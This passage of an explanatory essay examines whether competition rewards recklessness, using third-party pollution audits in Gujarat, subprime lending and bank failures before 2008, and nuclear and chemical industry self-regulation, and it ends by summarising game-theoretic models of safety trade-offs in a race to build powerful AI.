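Gujarat adopted the reform. According to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the trial, the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines required random assignment and checks on auditors' work. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits which plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. Its account describes the new rules but does not measure whether audits remained accurate once they covered the whole state.

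In August 2025 India's government issued national environmental audit rules. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules provide for auditors to be assigned at random. The environment minister has since described the audits as mandatory for companies with environmental permits, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt rolls out third-party environmental audits to curb illegal mining*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance. If regulators come to rely on those audits, auditors will again have a reason to compete for clients by being lenient.

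## Mortgage lenders before the crash of 2008

Unlike a garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test, a company that makes bad mortgages can go bankrupt because of them. But this often takes several years, and by then the company may have outgrown its more careful rivals. American home lending before 2008 shows how this delay affects competition.

The riskiest part of the business was subprime lending, to people with poor or short credit histories. Subprime loans grew from 9% of new American mortgages in 2000 to 20% in 2006 (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009, *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*). Many started with a low "teaser" interest rate that rose sharply after about two years.

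Suppose a family borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house and cannot afford the payments when the loan's interest rate goes up. If the house is now worth $220,000, the family can repay the lender in full by selling it or taking out a new loan. If it is worth $180,000, somebody loses at least $10,000. Careless loans therefore cost little more than careful ones while prices rise, but when prices fall, the losses come all at once. Unlike the reckless firms in the worked example, almost all the reckless lenders survive the boom, so other lenders are even more tempted to copy them.

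### Selling the loans

Many lenders also expected other people to bear the losses. A subprime lender typically made a loan with borrowed money, soon sold it to a Wall Street firm, and used the proceeds to make more loans. The firm pooled the loan with thousands of others and created bonds that were paid from the borrowers' repayments. It usually paid a rating agency to grade the bonds before selling them. If a borrower stopped paying a year later, the bondholders lost money.

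Bitner (2010), a former subprime lender, told the official inquiry into the crisis that this system had filled the industry with firms that had little or no stake in whether borrowers could pay. The Wall Street firms supplied the lending guidelines, but they and the investors claimed a legal status that protected them from liability if lenders or brokers broke the law, and everyone involved could blame somebody else.

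Suppose that careless checking earns a lender an extra $2 million in fees on a batch of loans and causes an extra $5 million in losses from defaults. A lender that keeps the loans is $3 million worse off, but one that sells them and bears only a tenth of the losses is $1.5 million better off.

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that when lenders in a city sold ten percentage points more of their mortgages within a year, subprime lenders' rejection rate fell by about 1.2 points in 2000–2003 and 2.3 points in 2004–2006. This fits the idea that selling loans made lenders careless but does not prove it, because lenders that wanted to expand quickly may have sold more loans to raise the money.

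A lender could still lose money on a loan it had sold. Sale contracts commonly required the lender to buy a loan back if the borrower defaulted almost immediately or if the lender had misdescribed the loan. Lenders therefore had to keep money in reserve for these repurchases, and setting aside less made them look more profitable.

### New Century

New Century, a company in Irvine, California, went public in 1997 and survived a subprime crash in the late 1990s, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2009). Its lending rose from $14 billion in 2002 to $60 billion in 2006 (CFO magazine, 2008), or about 44% a year. A cautious lender that also lent $14 billion in 2002 but grew by 10% a year would have lent about a third as much as New Century in 2006.

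In 2004 New Century's general counsel, Terry Theologides, warned that the company was judging borrowers' ability to pay by the teaser rate alone. He wrote that it should not make loans that would probably fail if the borrower could not refinance after two years, according to the ABA Journal's *New Century GC Sounded Early Warning About Subprime Exposure*. National Mortgage News' *Probe Faults New Century Management* reports that senior managers largely rejected or ignored staff advice to tighten standards that year. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that the company had taken power away from two risk-control departments that had noticed its loans getting worse.

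Michael Missal, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the collapse, asked directors and senior managers how they had judged the quality of a loan. According to the Orange County Business Journal, they told him that their standard was whether they could sell it to Wall Street, which meant that the loans met the standard until investors stopped buying them.

On February 7, 2007, New Century announced that it would correct its reported earnings for most of 2006, and less than eight weeks later it filed for bankruptcy. It had overstated its profits by setting aside too little for repurchases. Missal concluded that the overstated profits had brought top executives millions of dollars in inflated or undeserved bonuses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lender inflated its profit, report says*.

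Recklessness destroyed New Century, but only after years of rapid growth. Shareholders, bondholders and borrowers bore most of the losses, while the people who made the decisions had already collected their bonuses. The threat of bankruptcy does little to deter managers who can profit even if their company fails.

Frankel (2009) argues in *The risk of relying on reputational capital* that concern for reputation did not protect lenders' customers. Investors could have refused to buy from a lender known for bad loans. The big investment firms had the money and knowledge to see how little checking the lenders did, but they bought the loans anyway.

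The lenders that held back are harder to study, because a loan that a bank declines to make leaves little trace. Wells Fargo is one well-known example. It refused to offer a popular mortgage that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, and its managers later said that this had cost the bank market share. At the end of 2008 it bought Wachovia, a large bank that had been badly hurt by exactly these loans. A cautious lender that outlasts the boom can thus win back in one purchase more than it lost over several years. (Wells Fargo was only cautious by comparison. It made subprime loans too, and accepted $25 billion from the government in 2008.)

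### New lenders and falling standards

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues tested whether competition had lowered lending standards, using records of over 50 million mortgage applications in 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. They compared each area with itself in other years and allowed for changes in income, unemployment and house prices. Their main measure was the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down.

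| Typical increase (one standard deviation) in | Subprime denial rate | Prime denial rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of applications | down 4 points | up about 3 points |
| Number of competing lenders | down 3 points | no significant change |
| Growth of house prices | down 2 points | down 1 point |

The rise in the prime market disappeared after allowing for changes in who was applying, but the effects of applications and competitors in the subprime market remained.

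Dell'Ariccia and colleagues also looked at how established lenders responded when new ones arrived. When new subprime lenders' share of subprime applications was ten percentage points higher, established subprime lenders' rejection rate was about 1.5 points lower. This is a modest change, since they rejected about half of their applicants on average. The effect was much smaller among prime lenders, and indistinguishable from zero for all lenders together. The researchers think local lenders had to relax their standards to keep up with national companies that could borrow more cheaply. The newcomers paid about 2.7% on their debts, compared with 2.9% for the established lenders.

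If this is right, the lenders were adapting, like the crews that sailed in storms to keep their share of the catch. But the established lenders could also have turned fewer people away without changing their standards, if the weakest applicants went to the lenient newcomers. The evidence on loan size looks more like a real loosening of standards. Where there were more competitors, subprime lenders also approved larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Doubling the number of competitors went with an increase of about 0.18 in the ratio of loan to income, which averaged 1.9 across all lenders.

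The paper changed before it appeared in a journal. The published abstract of *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) emphasises growth in the demand for loans and does not mention new lenders, so I would put more weight on the finding that standards fell where demand boomed than on the estimate for new competitors.

### The same banks in two crises

Competition can select for reckless firms only if their recklessness lasts. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, tested whether it does, using 347 American financial firms, nearly all of them banks, that existed in both 1998 and 2006. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, investors fled from risky assets, and the average bank's shares fell by 26% before they recovered. Fahlenbrach and colleagues asked whether the banks that lost most then also lost most between July 2007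 and December 2008.

For every percentage point that a bank's shares lost in the 1998 crisis, they lost an extra 0.66 points a year in the crisis of 2007–08. A bank whose fall in 1998 was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse was also about 5 points more likely to fail by the end of 2009, compared with an average chance of 7.5%. Share prices over a similar stretch of 1997, when there was no crisis, did not predict how banks did in 2007–08. Having the same chief executive in both crises made no detectable difference.

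This persistence was limited. Fifty-one banks were in the worst third in both crises, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The study also leaves out banks that disappeared between the crises, and some of those may have been the most reckless.

The 51 repeat offenders grew much faster than other banks before each crisis. They also had more debt and relied more on short-term borrowing, which becomes dangerous in a panic because lenders can refuse to renew it. In 2006, short-term debt made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at other banks.

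Some managers did change course after 1998. A Goldman Sachs executive got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods, and a senior executive at Credit Suisse credited the lessons of 1998 for its relatively good performance in 2008. But Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in both crises, and it went bankrupt six months after he said in March 2008 that the firm had "learned a ton" from the first. Fahlenbrach and colleagues admit that some banks may have tried to choose safer investments after 1998 and been unlucky, since nobody can fully measure how risky an investment looked beforehand.

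A bank whose fall in 1998 was one standard deviation worse grew its assets about 1.9 percentage points a year faster from 2004 to 2006. After three years it would be about 5% larger, roughly enough to offset its 5-point higher chance of failure. This rough comparison ignores any faster growth before 2004, which would favour the reckless banks, and the losses of those that survived, which would count against them. But it suggests that even the worst financial crisis in decades may have done little more than cancel these banks' gains from the boom.

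One reason is that more careful banks shared much of the damage from the crisis. The average bank's shares fell at a rate of 31% a year between July 2007 and December 2008. The fifth of banks that had done worst in 1998 lost about 23 percentage points a year more than the fifth that had done best, so reckless banks did suffer larger losses.

### Does competition make banks riskier?

In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley argued that competition makes banks reckless by reducing what their owners stand to lose. A banking licence brings in steady profits when competitors are few, and the owners lose those profits if the bank fails.

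Suppose a bank's owners have put $20 million into it, and its licence is worth another $100 million in future profits. A gamble has a 90% chance of earning them $10 million and a 10% chance of destroying the bank. The expected gain is $9 million and the expected loss is $12 million, so they decline. If new competitors reduce the licence's value to $40 million, the expected loss falls to $6 million and the gamble becomes worth taking. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital, meaning money from their owners, and paid lower interest rates on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer.

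John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolo replied in 2005 that this argument leaves out how borrowers behave. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and a borrower who owes more has a stronger reason to gamble. Suppose a firm borrows $100 for a year and can choose between a safe project that pays $112 and a risky one that pays $117 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest, the safe project leaves the firm $7 and the risky one leaves it $6 on average, because the lender bears the loss if the project fails. At 10% interest, the safe project leaves only $2 and the risky one an average of $3.50. Competition can therefore make loans safer by lowering interest rates.

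Others have pointed out that lower rates also reduce what a bank earns from good loans, and it needs those earnings to cover its losses on bad ones. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

The evidence is also divided. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin studied changes in competition that came from outside the banks. They found that more competition made banks materially riskier and their licences less valuable, as Keeley would predict. But in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener found that competition removed weak banks in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, when banks that opened branches put pressure on their local rivals.

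*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability. It also found moderate publication bias, and showed that the estimates depend partly on how researchers define competition and stability. *Another Look at 'Bank Competition and Financial Stability'* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2020) repeated the analysis, then tried it on 35 other studies, and again found a negligible effect. The first paper's other findings were harder to reproduce, and they changed with how the studies were coded.

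This is evidence against any general rule that competition makes banks reckless, and so against the inevitability claim. It is weaker evidence about subprime lending, because New Century took no deposits, had no valuable banking licence to protect, and could sell its loans. The average effect may also be near zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. *Bank Competition and Stability* compares countries and reports that competition has a stronger effect on risk-taking where deposit insurance is more generous.

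### Rescues

Deposit insurance protects savers, but it also gives them little reason to avoid a reckless bank or demand more interest from it. A government rescue can have the same effect on a bank's other creditors. If the rescue protects the owners too, a reckless bank that competition would have removed stays in business. Suppose the licence in Keeley's example is still worth $100 million, and the owners expect an even chance that a rescue would save their whole stake. Their expected loss falls from $12 million to $6 million, so they take the gamble.

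Investors can take more risk merely because they expect a rescue. Before August 1998 many bought Russian debt because they believed that the International Monetary Fund and Western governments would never let Russia default. Russia defaulted that month, and some of them lost heavily. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose collapse could have hurt many large banks. The money came from private firms, but other investors may have concluded that the authorities would step in if enough of the financial system was at risk.

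Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that a bank's losses in 1998 predicted its losses in 2007–08 only among the larger half of their sample. Large banks may simply be harder to change. They may also have seen no need to change because they expected help, but the dividing line was only about $2 billion in assets, and a bank of that size could hardly count on a rescue. The pattern was no stronger among banks with over $50 billion, which had much better reason to expect one.

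Refusing all rescues would not necessarily protect cautious banks either. A failing firm has to sell its assets quickly, which lowers the value of similar assets held by others, and frightened investors may stop lending even to sound banks. A rescue that wipes out the owners and replaces the managers can limit this damage while still punishing recklessness, though it gives creditors less reason to be careful next time.

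### Capital rules

Regulators can also make owners risk more of their own money. In Keeley's example, competition had cut the value of the licence to $40 million, and the owners took the gamble because they had only $60 million to lose, the licence plus $20 million of their own money. If a rule makes them put in $60 million, they have $100 million to lose. Their expected loss of $10 million then exceeds their expected gain of $9 million, so they decline the gamble even though competition is as strong as before.

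Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that banks with more capital did better in 2007–08. But the existing rules had not forced the weaker banks to hold enough. At the end of 2006, every bank in the sample for which they had figures was above the legal minimum. The average bank's core capital was over 10% of its assets, weighted by how risky regulators considered each asset, and the lowest figure was 5.73%. This weighting helps only if regulators judge the risks correctly, and before the crisis many people thought highly rated mortgage bonds were very safe.

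After the crisis, the international agreement Basel III raised the minimum for core capital from 4% to 6%, added a buffer of 2.5%, and tightened the definition of capital. Congress also required firms that turn loans into bonds to keep at least 5% of the risk, although regulators exempted many mortgages that they considered safe. A 5% share is a weak deterrent, because in the earlier example of careless checking, a firm that earned the extra $2 million in fees would lose only $250,000 of the $5 million in defaults.

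Regulators have since loosened some of these rules. In November 2025 American regulators reduced a requirement that the largest banks hold capital against all their assets, however safe. They argued that the old rule had discouraged banks from holding government bonds. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the change because it would let the banks operate with less capital. The following month the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for core capital across the British banking system from 14% to 13%.

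## Self-regulation in the nuclear and chemical industries

Capital rules need a regulator to enforce them, but in 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and other firms had misjudged what a fall in house prices would cost them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cited the programme as a warning against self-policing without a strong government regulator. It used nuclear power as its example of an industry that had policed itself well. The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement.

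### Why one accident threatened every owner

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Owners of other reactors realised that another accident anywhere in the country might end the whole industry. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of how the industry then changed, takes its title from this idea.

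Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* why the threat was credible. Power companies can produce electricity in other ways, so a country can close all its reactors, and several European governments decided to do so after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. People regard banks as essential to the economy, so a reckless bank does not put its rivals at risk of closure in the same way.

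A shared danger gives owners a reason to watch one another, but it does not by itself make anyone careful. In the worked example, a disaster that destroyed every firm in the industry did not reduce the reckless firms' advantage.

Suppose a safety measure costs an owner $3 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident at its plant by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost that owner $1 billion and each of 25 other owners $400 million. The measure saves the first owner only $1 million a year on average, so that owner will not pay for it. It saves the other owners $10 million a year between them, so they would like to force the first owner to pay. But each of them saves only $400,000, which may not cover the cost of inspecting the plant, so they need to share that cost.

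### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

In December 1979 reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body with a board mainly of their chief executives. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or slightly less than $1 million per reactor. Companies paid according to how many reactors they owned.

At that time 26 companies operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of the inspectors on a typical team of 20 were permanent staff. Another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where it also watched crews respond to problems in a simulator. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies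 often cannot do.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because people who have risen to the top of a large company hate to look like poor performers. About 40% of sites received a 1, and another 40% to 50% received a 2. No site had received a 5, which triggers a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

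INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found that they were tactful, because chief executives worried that a blunt report might harm their companies. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive later said this had made discussions more candid.

The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the owners' property and lost output, can look at the grades and charges less for well-run sites. It would probably stop insuring a company that left INPO, though none had left by 2010. Owners therefore lose more by running a plant badly, but a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, limits what they must pay for harm to the public. Dubin and Rothwell point out in *Preparing for the Improbable* that Three Mile Island may have cost its owner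 more than it cost the public, whereas the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 did enormous damage far from the plant. They calculate that reactors would be safer if owners' payments under the act depended on each reactor's risk.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, can do that. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. More inspections, stern letters and a private meeting with the company's chief executive changed little. INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan for restarting the plant, a panel that INPO had assembled condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

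People in the industry came to regard Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power, but it is at least as good evidence of the NRC's importance. Embarrassment among peers had failed for well over a year before the NRC acted.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became safer and more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that the average plant produced less than 50% of its maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Owners normally run reactors whenever they can because they are cheap to run, so a low figure usually means something has gone wrong. Unplanned shutdowns also became less frequent after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the industry's rate of collective radiation accidents fell to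 a sixth of its level in the 1980s.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company with a reactor belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also changed its methods after 1979, and an industry research institute developed standard safety guidelines. Ownership became more concentrated, and the number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25. Some state regulators began to let owners earn more if their reactors ran more of the time, and wholesale electricity markets later had a similar effect.

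Because of INPO's secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether a site rated 1 is less likely to have an accident than a site rated 3, or whether inspectors have become more generous over the years. Some commentators argue that the NRC leaves too much of its own work to INPO. The watchdog group POGO, in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, complained that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made.

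### Reactors in competitive markets

Wholesale electricity markets allow a more direct test of the selection claim. For decades, regulated utilities had owned all the commercial reactors in the United States, and regulators had set prices that covered the utilities' costs. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated electricity, and independent companies that sold power at market prices bought 48 of the country's 103 reactors. These companies could keep whatever they saved on maintenance, so critics expected safety to suffer.

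Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others. INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups. Her measures were unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they point towards better safety. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points of capacity, so they had more operating time in which something could go wrong.

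Hausman suggests in a summary of the study (2014) that owners took more care because shutdowns had become expensive. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $55 a megawatt-hour and costs $15 a megawatt-hour to run, figures typical of those Taylor and Wolak give. Each day out of service costs the owner $960,000. If repairing a fault requires a one-day shutdown and ignoring it risks a sixty-day one, the repair pays for itself when that risk is above 1.7%. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs from customers had less reason to make this calculation.

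But the calculation can also favour recklessness. In the summer of 2011 the wholesale price in Texas reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour. If the price stayed there for five hours of the day, closing the reactor for the repair would cost $15.7 million, and the repair would pay for itself only if the risk of a long shutdown were above 27%. Taylor and Wolak worry that when prices are this high, owners of ageing reactors might keep them running despite safety concerns.

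Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the malfunction data and corrected what they considered errors in the method. This made the improvement much smaller, and indistinguishable from zero when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results don't show a general decline in safety, although a small decline would be hard to detect with so few events.

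None of this measures the risk of a catastrophe directly. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer malfunctions and fires are also less likely to melt down. Owners can also avoid unplanned shutdowns, at least for a while, by running reactors despite warning signs, but fires and enforcement actions fell as well, which makes this less likely to explain her results. She stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it might not apply to a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

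### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Canadian companies launched a code called Responsible Care in 1985, and in 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, made it compulsory for members. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

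The programme had ten guiding principles and more than a hundred management practices. Members had to work on reducing their waste, but the code set no target for the reduction. Each company assessed its own progress, without outside inspectors. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to comply.

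King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied whether self-regulation in the chemical industry worked without penalties. They used yearly reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

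The 130 firms in the programme in 1990 were larger than the rest, more specialised in chemicals, and better known to a sample of business students. They were also dirtier than other firms of their size and branch, and tended to work in dirtier branches. Firms with poor records may have joined to look respectable. The firms that joined after 1990 are better evidence for this, because they knew about the programme when they joined, and they were also somewhat dirtier than non-members. Many of the 130 earlier members had probably joined the association for other reasons, since it dated back to 1872 and required all its members to take part in the programme.

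The scores of the programme's members improved by about 0.045 less per year than those of comparable non-members, on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the estimate was still negative but could have been due to chance, because this comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They are therefore more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

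Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by less than 2 points among members. Estimates for individual plants show a smaller gap, with the rate rising by about 6 points at members' plants and 13 at other plants. Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

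Members may look worse than they were if they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. Emissions are also only part of what the code covered, and King and Lenox did not test whether members had fewer accidents, which Bhopal had made people fear. But King and Lenox's explanation of the result is plausible. Chemical companies were trying to protect a shared reputation, and pollution harmed them only when people noticed it and blamed the industry. Their association could therefore protect that reputation by changing what people thought, without making any plant cleaner.

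The industry later tightened the programme. In 2002, an industry representative responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*), saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members had to follow a new security programme with outside verification. The trade journalist Basta later described compliance and auditing as mandatory. Neither account compares members' emissions before and after these changes, so they don't show whether plants became cleaner. If members choose and pay their own certifiers, the Gujarat trial gives some reason to doubt the certificates.

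### What differed between the two industries

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programmes need pressure from outside, such as the threat of government regulation, and clear, impartial checks on members. The nuclear industry had both, and differed from chemicals in several other ways:

| | Nuclear power (2010) | Chemicals (1990s) |
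| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | all 26 companies operating reactors | about 160 of some 1,500 firms |
| What one company's disaster could cost the others | the right to run any reactor | public trust and freedom from stricter rules |
| Who checked members' conduct | visiting inspectors, many from other companies | each company itself |
| Who saw the results | every chief executive, and the regulator if problems were serious | the trade association |
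| Sanctions | higher premiums, loss of insurance, closure by the NRC | expulsion, which the association never used |

Firms have less incentive to watch each other when there are more of them. In the earlier example, an accident cost each of 25 other owners $400 million. If a chemical accident did the same total damage across 1,500 firms, each would lose less than $7 million, and most would do better to leave the policing to others. But King and Lenox suggest that very large companies like Du Pont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they gained from supporting the programme even if smaller firms did nothing.

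King and Lenox also note that price regulation had reduced competition among nuclear utilities, which may have allowed them to be careful. Hausman's results suggest this was not essential, since safety did not measurably fall when about half the reactors moved into competitive markets. INPO and the NRC remained in place, and they may have mattered more than protection from competition. But the nuclear and chemical industries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which of the other conditions was necessary.

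The oil industry had a self-regulator before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards, many of which the government adopted, but it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could easily meet. The commission thought that an organisation like INPO might do better. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists several obstacles: oil companies are more numerous than nuclear operators and use more varied methods, they have trade secrets to protect, and competition law makes it riskier for their executives to act together.

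Government regulation could also make drilling safer. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. For almost two decades, Britain had required operators to show that they had a complete system for managing safety, while the American Petroleum Institute had resisted a similar rule in the United States. Differences in equipment and working conditions may explain part of the gap, but a few reckless companies that worked only in America could not account for a gap this large.

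## Models and experiments of a technology race

In a race to develop a new technology, the first company to finish may take most of the reward, so a company that delays by a month to run a safety test can lose nearly all of it. A nuclear operator, by contrast, could not capture the whole electricity market by skimping on maintenance. Researchers have little data on how companies in a race make decisions about safety, so they have studied these decisions with mathematical models and, more recently, with volunteers and language models playing a simple game.

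### A model in which the highest score wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

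Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping all its precautions raises a team's score by at most 1. That has little effect on the outcome when skill levels range from 0 to 10, but almost entirely decides it when they range from 0 to 0.1.

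Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the difference between them matters only if the AI works. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

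s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en)

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows its own skill x but not its rivals', the less skilled teams take more risks. In the two-team example, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and the equilibrium safety level is x/2. The more skilled team always wins, and its skill is 2/3 on average. The winner's safety level is therefore 1/3 on average, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

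If every team knows how skilled the others are, only the gap Δ between the two most skilled teams matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team must lower its own to just under s − Δ. Its expected gain is then s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't be safer than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake. In the example, the gap is 1/3 on average, and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

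| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Its own skill, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's skill | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

These formulas apply when μ is too small for any team to reach complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give others for larger values, which are needed for some of the following results:

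| | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill range of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only unskilled teams cut corners, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

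In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. They suggest that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. They were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, so learning more about the race can make it more dangerous. But they admit that secrecy may make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

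When teams in this race know only their own skill, the more skilled ones are also more careful, so the most cautious team wins. Even that team is less cautious than it would have been without rivals, unless it is skilled enough to choose complete safety. The danger comes from every team adapting to the presence of the others, so replacing the most reckless team with an average one would not remove it.

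The model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for the winner and the losers, and it leaves out harm to the public. A team that cared about the public would be safer than the formulas predict, while one that expected others to bear the harm would be more reckless.

### When safe developers lose ground

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team works out its best choice, whereas Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let strategies spread by imitation. In their model, two developers race to complete W steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Each step also brings a smaller benefit, which the faster developer takes or the two share. A safe developer pays a cost at every step. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves v times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. It also earns nothing for any step at which others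 detect its conduct.

In the model, a hundred developers race in pairs, tend to copy those who are doing better, and occasionally try a strategy at random. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous step. The copying is adaptation, although evolutionary game theorists call it selection.

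The results depend on how long the race lasts. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit from each step is 4. If the race lasts 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step, so speed matters most. If it lasts a million steps, the prize averages only 0.01, so developers care mainly about the benefit from each step.

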